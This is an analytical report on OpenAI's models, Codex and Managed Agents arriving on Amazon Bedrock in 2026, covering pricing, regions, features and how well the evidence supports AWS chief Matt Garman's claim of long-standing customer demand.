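AWS first checks the key against the insurer's permissions in IAM, the system where AWS customers set which people and programs may use which services. If the insurer has set up PrivateLink, a private connection, the request reaches Bedrock without crossing the public internet.

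The request then joins a queue. When demand is high, AWS holds requests instead of rejecting them, so the claims software may have to wait but should not get an error. Each customer has a separate queue, and AWS saves the state of a request as it runs so that it doesn't have to start over if a machine fails. These details come from AWS's launch post, *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available*, as copied by HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college.

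The model runs on AWS's machines in Ohio and returns the summary. AWS promised not to use prompts or answers for training, or to share them with the companies that make the models. An insurer with strict rules on medical details in accident reports would still want that promise in its contract.

AWS records the call in CloudTrail, its log of who did what in an account, and charges for the tokens the model read and wrote. Some of Bedrock's usual records seem to have been missing at first. In April, Amazon had promised access through "the same Amazon Bedrock APIs and controls customers already use", but AWS did not announce until 17 August that Bedrock's own request logs would include usage of OpenAI's GPT models and that bills would show spending by model. The same notice, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026), also announced support for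 Converse, the interface that lets a program switch between different developers' models with few changes. A company that had built its software on Converse therefore had to wait eleven weeks after general release or write new code.

### Buying from AWS, OpenAI or Azure

The company the insurer buys from runs the model, sends the bill and takes the first call when something breaks. If the insurer buys from OpenAI, its requests may still run in an Amazon data centre, because OpenAI rents machines there. But OpenAI would process the data under its own terms, and the spending would not count toward any spending commitment the insurer has with AWS. If the insurer buys through Azure, Microsoft processes the data, and the spending can count toward a commitment to Microsoft.

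Garman told Thompson that Managed Agents customers who needed support would call AWS first, and that AWS would bring in OpenAI if it needed help with a bug. The insurer would have one number to call, but it would reach AWS staff, who did not build the model.

In November 2026 OpenAI made it easier to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, its chatbot for large organisations, through AWS Marketplace, where AWS sells other companies' software. OpenAI (2026) mentioned this in a post on 1 December but did not say that AWS would run the chatbot, so a company paying for ChatGPT through AWS cannot assume that its employees' questions stay on AWS.

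### Codex on Bedrock

Codex consists of a harness and a model, and only the model came to AWS. The harness runs on the programmer's computer, where it reads files, edits code and runs tests. Each time it uses the model, it sends a request, which can now go to Bedrock.

To make the change, a programmer names the model, the provider and the AWS region in a short configuration file, then restarts the program. Codex then uses a Bedrock key or the AWS credentials already on the computer. The programmer can also choose one of the two gpt-oss models, which cost far less to run.

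In April, Codex on Bedrock worked from the command line, in OpenAI's desktop app and in the code editor Visual Studio Code. By June it also worked in JetBrains' editors and Apple's Xcode. Customers pay only for tokens, with no per-user licence, so a company pays nothing for programmers who never use it.

Both companies said in April that more than 4 million people used Codex every week. That figure includes all Codex users, almost all of whom started before anyone could run it through Bedrock.

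### General availability and the map of regions

AWS announced on 1 June 2026 that all customers could use GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex in production, not just in trials (*GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available*, 2026). At first, GPT-5.5 was available only in Ohio, and GPT-5.4 only in Ohio and Oregon. Ten days later, AWS added Northern Virginia for both models (*OpenAI GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 models now available*, 2026).

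On 1 June OpenAI had also written that its models and Codex were available in GovCloud, the separate AWS regions for US government agencies and companies that handle sensitive government data. This was slightly early and rather broad, since AWS (2026) announced GPT-5.4 in only one of the two GovCloud regions, on 3 June, and did not mention GPT-5.5. The next models took longer to reach GovCloud. AWS put all three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna, on general sale on 9 July. Terra and Luna reached both GovCloud regions on 24 August, in a release that did not include Sol, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

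From August, customers could also send a request from one region and let AWS process it in another that had spare capacity. According to Dickens in *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, customers could use GPT-5.6 from more than 25 regions. AWS offers two versions of this routing. "Geo" keeps the request within an area such as the United States, while "Global" can send it to any commercial region that has the model.

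The difference matters a great deal outside America. *GPT-6 Astra*, AWS's technical page for the model it released in September, lists 17 regions from which customers can call the model, including Frankfurt, Ireland, London, Paris and Stockholm. From those five, Global routing is the only option. If a German insurer sent the model an accident report from Frankfurt, AWS could process it in Oregon. An insurer whose rules required the data to stay in Europe could not use the model. Oregon is the only region where AWS guarantees to process requests locally.

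### Prices

In June, AWS charged the same price per token as OpenAI, with no added fee. By September, this was true only for customers who accepted Global routing. The table gives the prices for GPT-6 Astra in US dollars per million tokens. The prices for buying directly from OpenAI come from *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026), a post by a software developer who tracks new models.

| Where the customer buys | Input | Output |
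|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, directly | $10 | $50 |
| Bedrock, Global routing | $10 | $50 |
| Bedrock, within the US or in one region | $11 | $55 |

To summarize a 3,000-token accident report in 300 tokens, the insurer pays 4.5 cents with Global routing, or 4.95 cents if it keeps the report in the United States. For 100,000 reports a year, the total cost is $4,500 or $4,950. The extra $450 would matter little to a company with a large AWS commitment to use up.

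These prices apply to requests of up to 272,000 tokens. Above that, input costs twice as much and output 1.5 times as much. Text that the model has recently processed costs a tenth of the normal input price, which especially helps agents, because their software resends a growing record to the model at every step.

Token prices are a poor guide to what a job costs. Altman told Thompson that GPT-5.5 cost much more per token than GPT-5.4 but needed far fewer tokens to reach the same answer.

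### What Bedrock lacked

When GPT-5.5 became generally available, customers could call it only through OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API. Many existing programs use the older Chat Completions interface, which AWS did not announce support for until the August update. Until then, companies had to adapt those programs to the Responses API before they could use GPT-5.5 through AWS.

AWS does not support Bedrock's Priority or Flex tiers for GPT-6 Astra. Priority offers faster answers at a higher price, and Flex offers a lower price to customers who will wait. OpenAI uses the same two names for tiers of its own API.

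AWS also runs the model at two endpoints, one that supports Converse and one that can keep processing in a single region. Neither does both, so a bank that must keep its data in Oregon can't use Converse and may also have to do without the fuller logs that AWS introduced with it.

Customers can also misjudge their usage limits. At the address that supports Converse, AWS counts each output token as ten against a customer's per-minute allowance. The insurer's request would use 6,000 tokens of its allowance, although the model handles only 3,300. With an allowance of a million tokens a minute, the insurer could summarise about 166 reports a minute instead of about 300.

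### Newer models, and Azure's head start

AWS added OpenAI's models steadily through the rest of the year. Some went on sale to everyone, while OpenAI offered its cybersecurity models, under the name Daybreak, only to customers it considered eligible. These models can find exploitable flaws in software, an ability as useful to attackers as to defenders.

| Date in 2026 | What arrived on Bedrock | Who could use it |
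|---|---|---|
| 28 April | GPT-5.4 and Codex | Selected customers |
| 1 June | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex | All customers |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | All customers |
| 11 August | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive security work | Eligible customers |
| 8 September | GPT-6 Astra | All customers |
| By 18 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Listed with prices |
| By 1 December | GPT-6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna for security work | Eligible customers |

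Azure had GPT-6 Astra five days before AWS, under the head start that the April amendment promised. Microsoft began offering the model on 3 September through a limited access programme in Foundry, Azure's counterpart to Bedrock, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026). AWS put it on general sale on 8 September, so some Azure customers outside the programme may have had no head start.

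The gap looks even shorter for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Early the next morning, ModelIndex's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price tracker, listed it on Bedrock and Azure at OpenAI's price of $8 for input and $40 for output. Both clouds charged 10 percent more to keep requests in the United States. The listing is weaker evidence than a notice from AWS, since it could have appeared before customers had access.

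The record is less complete for the smaller GPT-6 models. Microsoft announced Sol and Luna on Azure on 22 September (Moneypenny, *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry*, 2026). By December, eligible AWS customers could use both models for security work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also wrote that developers on Bedrock could use Astra and its "other frontier models", without naming them. GPT-6.2 Cyber was still "coming soon".

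AWS customers waited more than five weeks after release for general access to GPT-5.5, but apparently only about a day for GPT-6.2 Astra. If that holds, Azure's right to go first now gives it very little advantage, at least for OpenAI's main models.

### How Managed Agents works

AgentCore includes memory, a safe place to run code and a permissions system, and customers can connect these parts to a model from any developer. Garman said that engineers from AWS and OpenAI had built Managed Agents from these parts and OpenAI's models.

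OpenAI supplied the harness it uses for Codex. In the burst-pipe example, the harness would put together each request to the model and act on the reply, while AgentCore would provide the agent's computing environment. The model runs entirely on Bedrock, so none of the three model calls would go to Azure, which had been the point in dispute with Microsoft.

Each agent has its own AWS identity and a log of its actions. The insurer could let the claims agent read customers' policies but not the payroll, and could later see which agent had approved a payment. Enforcing a rule such as the $5,000 limit might take more work. Amazon listed enforcement of such rules among the capabilities that AgentCore and Managed Agents would provide as customers' use of agents grew.

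The blogger dgallitelli pointed out that Managed Agents was one of three overlapping AWS products for running agents. Another, AgentCore Runtime, had been on general sale since October 2025 and runs agent software that customers bring themselves. The third was AWS's own harness, which entered public preview on 22 April, six days before the OpenAI launch. A customer who chose the wrong product might have to rebuild later or pay for machines it did not need.

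Thompson asked whether the OpenAI models would run on Trainium. Garman replied that some of the system would run on Trainium and some on GPUs, and that Trainium's share would grow, though neither he nor Altman gave a figure. Altman said he was "quite excited to get these models running on Trainium", which suggests that much of that work still lay ahead in April. The insurer would be unable to tell which chip had produced an answer, and Garman argued that most customers would never need to know.

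### The long preview of Managed Agents

Managed Agents was the product AWS and OpenAI had spent the most effort explaining, and it was the slowest to arrive. In April, Amazon said customers could use it to deploy "production-ready" agents quickly and easily. When the models and Codex went on general sale in June, AWS wrote that Managed Agents was "coming soon" and pointed customers to a form to register interest.

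In mid-November the product page was still titled *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*. On 1 December, seven months after the launch, OpenAI described the product as in public preview. Customers no longer needed an invitation to try it, but AWS had not yet made it generally available.

The companies have not explained the delay. The work may have been hard. In September, Wood, the AWS executive, told Haranas that the companies were building a "next-generation harness", so they may have been replacing parts of the April version before releasing it widely. The amendment had also made the product less urgent, because AWS could now earn money from OpenAI's ordinary API.

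In April, Altman had told Thompson that OpenAI was offering the managed agent product "exclusively with Amazon". On 10 September OpenAI launched a managed service for long-running agents, which it runs itself on the same Codex harness (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). Customers such as the insurer could now buy a close substitute without AWS, although the new service did not put the Amazon product on a rival cloud.

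AWS did not keep the format exclusive to OpenAI either. When Thompson asked in April whether AWS would build a similar service for other developers' models, Garman said that it was focused on OpenAI for now, and that "the fullness of time is a long time". Just over seven months later, on 2 December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) introduced Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, built around the models of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor.

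## Garman's own words: who asked, for what, and since when

On 28 April 2026, Garman said both on stage in San Francisco and in a television interview with Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow that customers had been asking for OpenAI's models for a really long time. In the published versions of both, he doesn't name any customer who had asked or say when the requests began. His other remarks that day, and in the Stratechery interview four days earlier, narrow down what he meant.

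### The versions of the remark

Garman made the stage remark during a panel with Dresser and Liguori. About 67 minutes into the event video (AWS, 2026), the host asks him what is "now possible for customers", and the remark was probably part of his answer.

Reporters quoted different parts of what Garman said. Only Runtime quotes the sentence "This is what our customers have asked for for a really long time." In Fierce Network's *AWS seizes on Microsoft’s OpenAI breakup with enterprise play*, Garman phrases the request as a question from customers, "how can we get OpenAI models inside of AWS?" GeekWire quotes only what he said about customers' applications, data and security.

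All three outlets quote Garman as saying that AWS had forced customers to go elsewhere for OpenAI's models. The wording differs slightly, but the meaning is the same. Runtime has "we forced them", the other two have "we've forced them", and only Fierce Network includes his remark that customers "didn't like that".

SiliconANGLE's report is more likely to mislead. It quotes Garman as saying that AWS no longer has to "force people to make that choice", and explains that customers are no longer limited to models from Amazon and Anthropic, which makes the choice sound like one between models. Fierce Network's longer quotation shows that he meant a choice between staying inside AWS and leaving it to get OpenAI's models.

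In Dailymotion's copy of the television interview, Garman uses almost the same words as on stage, but begins with "I think". Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) leaves those two words out, and so does a transcript of the podcast version, Bloomberg's *AWS CEO Matt Garman Talks OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). Garman says "I think" in most of his answers, including those about his own products, so it is probably a habit rather than a sign of doubt.

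The CEOInterviews.AI machine transcript of the Bloomberg interview *Amazon Inks Deal with OpenAI, Plans New AWS Applications* (2026) gets the model names wrong. It has Garman saying that o4-mini is available in preview and that o3 will follow. The Dailymotion captions have 5.4 and 5.5, which matches what Axios and Fierce Network reported from the stage. The mistake is serious because OpenAI was already comparing its open-weight models with o3 and o4-mini in August 2025, so anyone relying on the transcript would think that AWS had waited years for two old models. The transcript also gives the name of Amazon Quick, a new desktop assistant, as "Q".

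### What customers had asked for

Ludlow asked Garman whether he meant frontier models and not just open-weight ones. "That's right," Garman replied, adding that AWS had offered open-weight models "for a while". When OpenAI's open-weight models arrived on AWS in August 2025, Garman announced on LinkedIn that "OpenAI is coming to AWS", CRN reported. He later said these were not the models customers had been waiting for.

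Customers could not have spent years asking for Bedrock Managed Agents either. OpenAI and Amazon announced it only in February, and Liguori told the audience that "we had nothing eight weeks ago", according to SiliconANGLE's *Putting AI to work* (2026). Some customers had probably wanted help with agents for longer. Garman told Thompson that each customer had been left to connect the models to its own data and applications. But AWS and OpenAI, not their customers, came up with the product.

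Garman also told Ludlow that customers were saying they would love to run Codex through Bedrock. OpenAI launched the coding agent only in 2025, so this request was about a year old at most.

That leaves the frontier models. A customer who asked in 2023 would have wanted GPT-4, and one who asked in early 2026, GPT-5.4, so the long-standing request must have been for OpenAI's best model at the time, available on Bedrock like any other model.

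### How long is "a really long time"?

AWS had no catalogue similar to Bedrock, its service for accessing AI models, until it launched Bedrock in 2023. Azure customers could build on OpenAI's models by January 2023. Customers could therefore have been asking for the same thing on AWS for a little over three years, but not much longer, when OpenAI's models launched there in 2026.

Garman himself gave a shorter period, saying that AWS had forced customers to go elsewhere "for the last couple of years". Taken literally, that means since the spring of 2024. He became chief executive in May 2024 (Oreskovic, 2026, *AWS CEO Matt Garman sees huge business opportunity for Amazon*), so he may have been thinking of his own time in charge. He was also well placed to hear such requests before then, because his previous job included running AWS's sales, according to his biography on AWS's page for the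 event.

He seems to have used these phrases loosely. In the Ludlow interview, he used "a while" for the almost nine months that AWS had offered the open-weight models. He also said that Amazon Connect, AWS's software for call centres, had worked with Salesforce's products "for a really long time", and by his account Connect was about ten years old. Two to three years is a reasonable estimate for the OpenAI requests, which is a long time in a market that barely existed before ChatGPT.

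If Garman was right that the partnership began six to nine months before the launch, customers would have been asking for at least a year before it began. Microsoft's exclusivity is enough to explain the wait.

Garman told Heath that the main aim was to get OpenAI's technology to AWS customers, adding, "That's what they wanted, and that's what we wanted." He had just been talking about the partnership, so "they" could mean either the customers or OpenAI. The quote is therefore not clear further evidence of customer demand.

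### Could AWS customers already use OpenAI's models?

Some coverage of the launch gave the impression that AWS customers had needed to move to Microsoft to use OpenAI's models. Oreskovic wrote that OpenAI's GPT models had until then been available only through Microsoft's cloud. Ludlow likewise said that in 2023 the models were "only available on Azure". He asked Garman what AWS customers had done about it: did they "literally open Azure accounts", and was that how Garman knew AWS needed the models?

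Garman said customers often ran every part of an application in AWS except the OpenAI model, which they got directly from OpenAI "or through Azure or somewhere else". He did not say how many customers used each route or whether their behaviour had influenced AWS.

He had been more definite in the Stratechery interview. When Thompson asked whether companies that built directly on OpenAI's API were likely to use AWS for their ordinary computing, Garman called this "a very common pattern" among startups.

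AWS customers generally had access to OpenAI's models, because Microsoft's exclusivity had never stopped a company like the insurer from calling OpenAI's API directly.

A company whose own rules forbade sending customer records to another supplier could not use OpenAI's API for work that involved those records. Garman told Thompson that customers worried about making a mistake with AI that would end their company, and that those in cautious industries moved faster when they could keep an agent inside boundaries they controlled. Some of them had very likely gone without OpenAI's models, but he did not say so or give an example.

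### Why AWS customers wanted the models inside AWS

The reasons Garman gave on stage were that customers ran their production applications (those a business relies on, as opposed to trials) in AWS, kept their data there, and trusted its security. He gave Ludlow the same three reasons.

To use OpenAI directly, the insurer would have to vet a second supplier, protect a second set of keys and search a second set of logs when something went wrong. The accident reports would also leave the system where the insurer had already decided who could read what. A bank might spend months approving such an arrangement. A startup with three programmers and no confidential records might not care about any of this, which would explain why so many startups used OpenAI directly.

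OpenAI's executives gave much the same reason. Altman said in his video message that AI systems need to "fit in the environments where companies already run their businesses", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Amazon touts a 'major expansion' with OpenAI as Microsoft ties loosen* (2026), a copy of an Associated Press report. Dresser said on stage that she had met hundreds of business customers in her four months at OpenAI, and that they wanted powerful models in an environment they already trusted. She had made a similar point two weeks earlier in a memo to her staff, writing that the Microsoft partnership had limited OpenAI's ability to reach businesses "where they are", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). She had less reason to flatter AWS in the memo than at the launch, although she also wanted her staff to sell through it.

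It is less clear that customers asked for billing through AWS. Garman did not mention billing in the quoted parts of his stage remarks or when he explained to Ludlow why customers wanted the models in AWS. The point about cloud commitments comes from AWS's marketing, such as its blog post about the launch. Finance departments would probably welcome the billing arrangement, and SiliconANGLE expected it to simplify purchasing, but neither point shows that customers had asked for it.

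This reading of the remark fits Garman's words best. According to Fierce Network, customers asked how to get the models "inside of AWS", which someone already using them elsewhere might well ask. But this reading makes "forced" sound rather strong, since many customers had already learned to live with the inconvenience of going to OpenAI directly.

### Customer demand or a gap in AWS's catalogue?

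A less flattering interpretation is that AWS was losing business to Microsoft and presented this problem as a customer request. Bloomberg Law opened its account of the launch by saying that Amazon had watched for three years as cloud customers who wanted OpenAI's latest models "took their business to Microsoft".

AWS had a commercial reason to want the models. When the insurer sent a report to OpenAI or Azure, AWS earned nothing from the request, except perhaps indirectly if OpenAI was renting its machines. Once the model was on Bedrock, AWS could earn money from each request. Garman told Oreskovic that the new partnership included a revenue share, though he would not give the terms. He also told Ludlow that a lot of AWS's AI revenue came from customers using frontier models through Bedrock, so one of its most important AI businesses had been missing OpenAI's models.

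Investors were interested in the same customers. Fierce Network reported that Dan Salmon, an analyst at New Street Research, wondered whether AWS could now win more work from customers who had previously used OpenAI's models through Azure. A company that has already connected its software to Azure may see no reason to switch.

On 24 April, Thompson asked both chief executives whether the new product was simply a way to meet customer demand, a suggestion he called "a bit of a cynical view". He suggested that OpenAI might have customers who wanted its models but would not move out of AWS, and that AWS might have customers begging it to get those models. Because AWS was the largest cloud, the total need would be "astronomical".

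Altman said he was thrilled to reach AWS's customers and agreed that this was "a true statement". Garman said "That part is definitely true", and that his customers were very excited to get OpenAI's technology. Both men accepted the simple explanation when Thompson offered it. But Garman was only agreeing with Thompson's description of customers begging, and he spoke of their excitement in the present, which does not show how long anyone had been asking.

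Altman then said he hoped that in a year people would remember the new agent product, rather than that they could "finally" get OpenAI's models through AWS. Garman said he could not agree more, and that access to the models was "great and is nice" but they were all "super excited about" the new product.

Four days later, Garman told an audience that access to the models was what customers had wanted for a really long time. This may not mean he had changed his mind, since Microsoft's exclusivity had ended by then and he could sell the models on their own. He still praised the agent product to Ludlow, predicting that it would "take off like gangbusters". But the change of emphasis suggests that what he said customers wanted most depended partly on what AWS was allowed to sell at the time.

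AWS could have had both a gap in its catalogue and customers who wanted it filled, and the gap would have cost AWS very little if nobody had asked. The cynical interpretation matters mainly if Garman exaggerated how many customers asked or how much they cared, and his interviews give little evidence either way. When Ludlow asked him for one metric that showed demand for OpenAI's models, he chose the recent growth of Codex, almost all of which had happened outside AWS. Perloff's *OpenAI's AWS Push Comes As Customers Embrace Rivals*, written before the models reached Bedrock, reports that some AWS customers were content with what they had.

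### What AWS said while it lacked the models

AWS's leaders had earlier described the situation differently. Adam Selipsky, Garman's predecessor, repeatedly argued that being first would not matter much because generative AI was only just getting started. Runtime thought he was trying to buy time. At AWS's New York Summit, probably in July 2025, Garman conceded to Fortune that AWS had lacked "some of the whiz-bangy things that you could get out there quickly" after ChatGPT appeared.

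In a December 2024 profile of Garman, Fortune (2024) quoted an outsider who said more bluntly that many people in the industry would not think of AWS as even their third choice for AI. A year later, at AWS's re:Invent conference, Garman acknowledged past questions about "whether we'd missed the wave". He told Axios that these questions were now out of date, because most people were building their production systems in AWS thanks to what it had built in the past couple of years (Axios' *AWS CEO stakes claim in AI race*).

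In December 2025, the production systems on AWS were evidence that AWS was doing well without OpenAI's frontier models. In April 2026, Garman used the same systems to explain why customers had needed those models all along. Both claims can be true, since a customer can be happy with AWS and still want another product from it. But AWS had little reason to talk about that need before it could offer the models.

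None of these earlier remarks mentions customers asking for OpenAI. That omission is only weak evidence that customers were not asking, because companies rarely advertise a product that only a competitor can sell.

AWS's other argument was about choice. Garman told Ludlow that AWS had built Bedrock from the start to offer "all of the best models available". By that standard, the catalogue was incomplete until OpenAI's frontier models joined it. AWS also argues that no single model is best for everything, which makes any one gap seem less serious. In October 2026 Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's work with resellers and other partners, was still saying that there "isn't one model to rule them all" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*). The argument was convenient for AWS both when it lacked OpenAI's best models and later, when it had to keep OpenAI and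 Anthropic happy.

### "We forced them"

Garman admitted that AWS had forced customers to go elsewhere, but he didn't mention Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, which kept the frontier models off Bedrock no matter how many customers asked for them.

Garman was talking about the last couple of years, when the decision was up to Microsoft and OpenAI. AWS had played some part earlier, when it lost OpenAI to Azure in 2016, but nothing he said suggests that he had this in mind.

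He may simply have been taking the customers' side, since a customer who cannot find a product in AWS's catalogue has little reason to care whose contract is responsible. He also showed no wish to quarrel with Microsoft. When Ludlow pointed out that Microsoft would still receive a share of OpenAI's revenue, Garman said "that's okay" and compared it to the Windows licences that AWS had supported since 2007 or 2008. (He could not resist adding that customers found SQL Server, Microsoft's database, ran "way better" on AWS than on Azure.)

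Blaming the contract would also have been awkward because OpenAI had signed it, and OpenAI's chief revenue officer was sitting next to Garman.

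## Evidence of customer demand beyond Garman's word

The best evidence that AWS customers wanted OpenAI's models on Bedrock would be how much they spent on them there, since most could have bought them from OpenAI or Azure instead. A list of companies running important software on the models would be nearly as good. Figures on how companies bought other models are less direct, and a seller's account of how enthusiastic its customers are is weaker still. Much of the public evidence is of these weaker kinds.

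### Dresser's memo

In her April memo to staff, which CNBC obtained, Dresser complained that the Microsoft partnership kept OpenAI from reaching businesses where they were. "For many that's Bedrock," she added, in the passage GeekWire quotes. She described demand since OpenAI announced the Amazon partnership in late February as "frankly staggering".

Dresser's message supports Garman's claim from OpenAI's side of the deal. She named Bedrock specifically, and she was writing to salespeople who would have noticed if customers weren't asking for it.

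However, the quoted parts include no figures for calls, customers or dollars, and her claim about demand covers only about six weeks. Quartz reports that she joined OpenAI in December, so she could not say from her own experience there what customers had wanted in 2023 or 2024. She also wrote about "our customers", meaning OpenAI's. Many of them probably used AWS too, but they would not include a company that had asked AWS for the models for years and never contacted OpenAI.

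It is also unclear what these customers wanted. In mid-April Azure was still the only cloud that could host OpenAI's ordinary API, so the Amazon "offering" in the memo must have been the agent products. Some customers may have wanted agents, and others may have hoped to get GPT-5.4 on Bedrock. None of them could buy anything yet, and asking about a product did not commit them to buying it.

Dresser wanted her staff to sell through AWS. Axios reported that she told them OpenAI was "firing on all cylinders" to make AWS a "scaled distribution channel". Business customers provided 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue at the time, and she had told CNBC that she expected them to match consumers by the end of the year. As a sales chief with that target, she would probably have described demand for a new product as strong even if it was only moderate.

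### What the Codex figure measures

The only metric of demand Garman gave Ludlow was Codex's growth from 2 million users to 4 million in a couple of weeks, according to Dailymotion's copy of the interview.

Almost all of those users had started using Codex outside Bedrock, which began offering it only that day. By 1 June, when AWS opened Codex on Bedrock to everyone, OpenAI said Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. Not much of that increase can have come through Bedrock either.

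The figure is good evidence that programmers liked Codex. It also suggests that Codex could spread quickly without AWS's help, which slightly weakens Garman's argument. But it leaves out the customers he was describing, programmers whose employers would not allow Codex until it ran inside AWS.

A more useful figure would be the number of people who switched Codex to Bedrock once they could. AWS should be able to estimate this, because those requests go to its own machines.

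Garman was more careful when Ludlow asked whether demand for OpenAI's models on AWS exceeded supply. "It's the first day, so I can't tell you that," he replied.

### Buying direct or through a cloud

OpenAI's earlier sales offer a clue to how companies prefer to buy its models. In about 2024, its annualized revenue (a recent period's revenue projected over a full year) was $3.4 billion. The Information reported that only 5 percent of that came from OpenAI's cut of Microsoft's sales on Azure.

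The 5 percent figure understates what customers spent on OpenAI's models through Azure, because it counts only OpenAI's cut, about $170 million, and not the full price they paid. If OpenAI received a fifth of each sale, for example, those customers were spending about $850 million a year. The total also includes ChatGPT subscriptions, which many people bought for themselves and would never have bought through a cloud provider. Companies that kept everything on AWS couldn't buy the models there, so the figure doesn't measure what they would have bought if they could.

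Anthropic is a better comparison because its customers could choose to buy its Claude models directly from Anthropic, on Bedrock or on Google's cloud. Ludlow suggested to Garman that Anthropic had gained customers from Bedrock and Bedrock had gained customers from Claude. Garman agreed and said he expected the same with OpenAI.

The table combines three accounts of the documents Anthropic prepared for its stock market listing. The revenue figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The cloud shares for 2023 to 2025 come from *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. The share for 2026 comes from *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). The dollar amounts in the last two columns are calculated from these figures.

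| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through clouds | Through clouds | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million | $36 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | $262 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion | $8.5 billion |

By 2025, almost half of Anthropic's sales came through cloud providers. The share among businesses was probably higher, because the rest includes sales to individual subscribers. This is the best evidence here that many companies like to buy AI models from a cloud provider they already use, even when they could buy directly from the developer. If OpenAI's customers are similar, many would have used its models on Bedrock had they been available there.

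The figures do not isolate Bedrock, though. Those for 2023 to 2025 combine Amazon and Google, and Microsoft also sells Claude. A few large buyers may also have strongly affected the shares. Two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so if both bought through a cloud, they made up about half of the cloud total.

The figures also don't show that Bedrock caused Anthropic's growth. In the first half of 2026, when revenue rose most in dollar terms, the share from cloud platforms barely changed, so sales outside them were growing about as fast. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest catalyst. Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion by February, and a product that popular would have raised sales through every channel.

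The cloud companies' sales efforts are another possible cause. In its prospectus, Anthropic credited their large sales networks with helping it reach customers. Amazon and Google also owned stakes in Anthropic, so they had an extra reason to recommend Claude. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its stake, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's absence may also have helped Claude's sales on Bedrock. In 2025, the insurer could choose Claude there but not GPT-5. Some of Claude's sales may therefore have come from companies that would have preferred OpenAI, which would support Garman's claim. Other companies may have tried Claude because OpenAI's models weren't available, then been happy to stay with it. The sales figures don't show how many companies were in each group.

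### Customers named after the launch

OpenAI quoted two companies when its models went on general sale on AWS in June. Autodesk, which makes design software, said its teams "are evaluating" how the models and Codex could help them. Amgen, a drug company, called AWS "an important new path to explore and scale" what the models could do.

Neither company described anything it was already running in production. This is unsurprising, because most customers had not had access before that day, the first of general sale, and large companies often take months to approve new software. Autodesk's statement is evidence of little more than interest, since a company can evaluate a product and then decide against it.

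Amgen's wording is slightly more informative. The phrase "new path" suggests that the company already had another way to use OpenAI's models. Amgen also mentioned the security and governance rules it would apply on AWS. This fits the reading of Garman's remark that customers could get the models elsewhere but preferred to have them inside AWS. However, OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and such statements usually go through several rounds of editing.

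### Amazon's results

Amazon reported that Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on it. This was the first full quarter in which all customers could buy OpenAI's frontier models on Bedrock. Jassy told investors that Bedrock was AWS's fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service and that he thought it could become as large as EC2, AWS's main business of renting out computers (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

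These figures cover every developer's models, and Amazon did not give OpenAI's share. Claude alone might explain most of the growth. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, as Rijo notes, and roughly half of its sales came through cloud providers, so Bedrock would have grown a lot in 2026 even without GPT-5.5.

Token counts also tend to exaggerate growth in demand. A company that replaces a simple summarising tool with an agent may use many times more tokens for the same number of claims, because agents resend so much text. Spending is a better measure, and among the largest companies it grew less than half as fast as Bedrock's total token volume.

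AWS's total sales are even less useful as evidence of customer demand for OpenAI's models. D'Innocenzio reported that they rose 39.3 percent to $46 billion in the third quarter, after growing 37 percent in the second. But these sales include the rent OpenAI pays AWS for computers, so faster growth doesn't show that customers were using the models. The $38 billion contract of November 2025 averages about $1.4 billion a quarter. If OpenAI was paying that much by the summer, about a tenth of AWS's $13 billion increase over the year came from OpenAI's rent, not from customers using GPT-5.5.

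Amazon's product decisions are a small sign of demand. In the months before the results, Amazon added GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol to Bedrock, and built a web search tool for OpenAI's models. AWS can see how much customers use each model, and would have had less reason to build extra features for models few of them used. But Amazon owned shares in OpenAI and may have wanted to support OpenAI's models regardless of demand.

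Jassy told investors that most customers would use several models, often within the same application. If he is right, an AWS customer who was happy with Claude could still have wanted GPT-5.5 as well. But Amazon sells many models, and Jassy made this prediction while arguing that no single developer would dominate.

Dresser's claim about the agent products cannot yet be checked against sales, because Bedrock Managed Agents was still in preview at the time of these results. Garman had told Ludlow in April that it would be generally available in "the next couple of weeks".

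### What OpenAI counts as revenue

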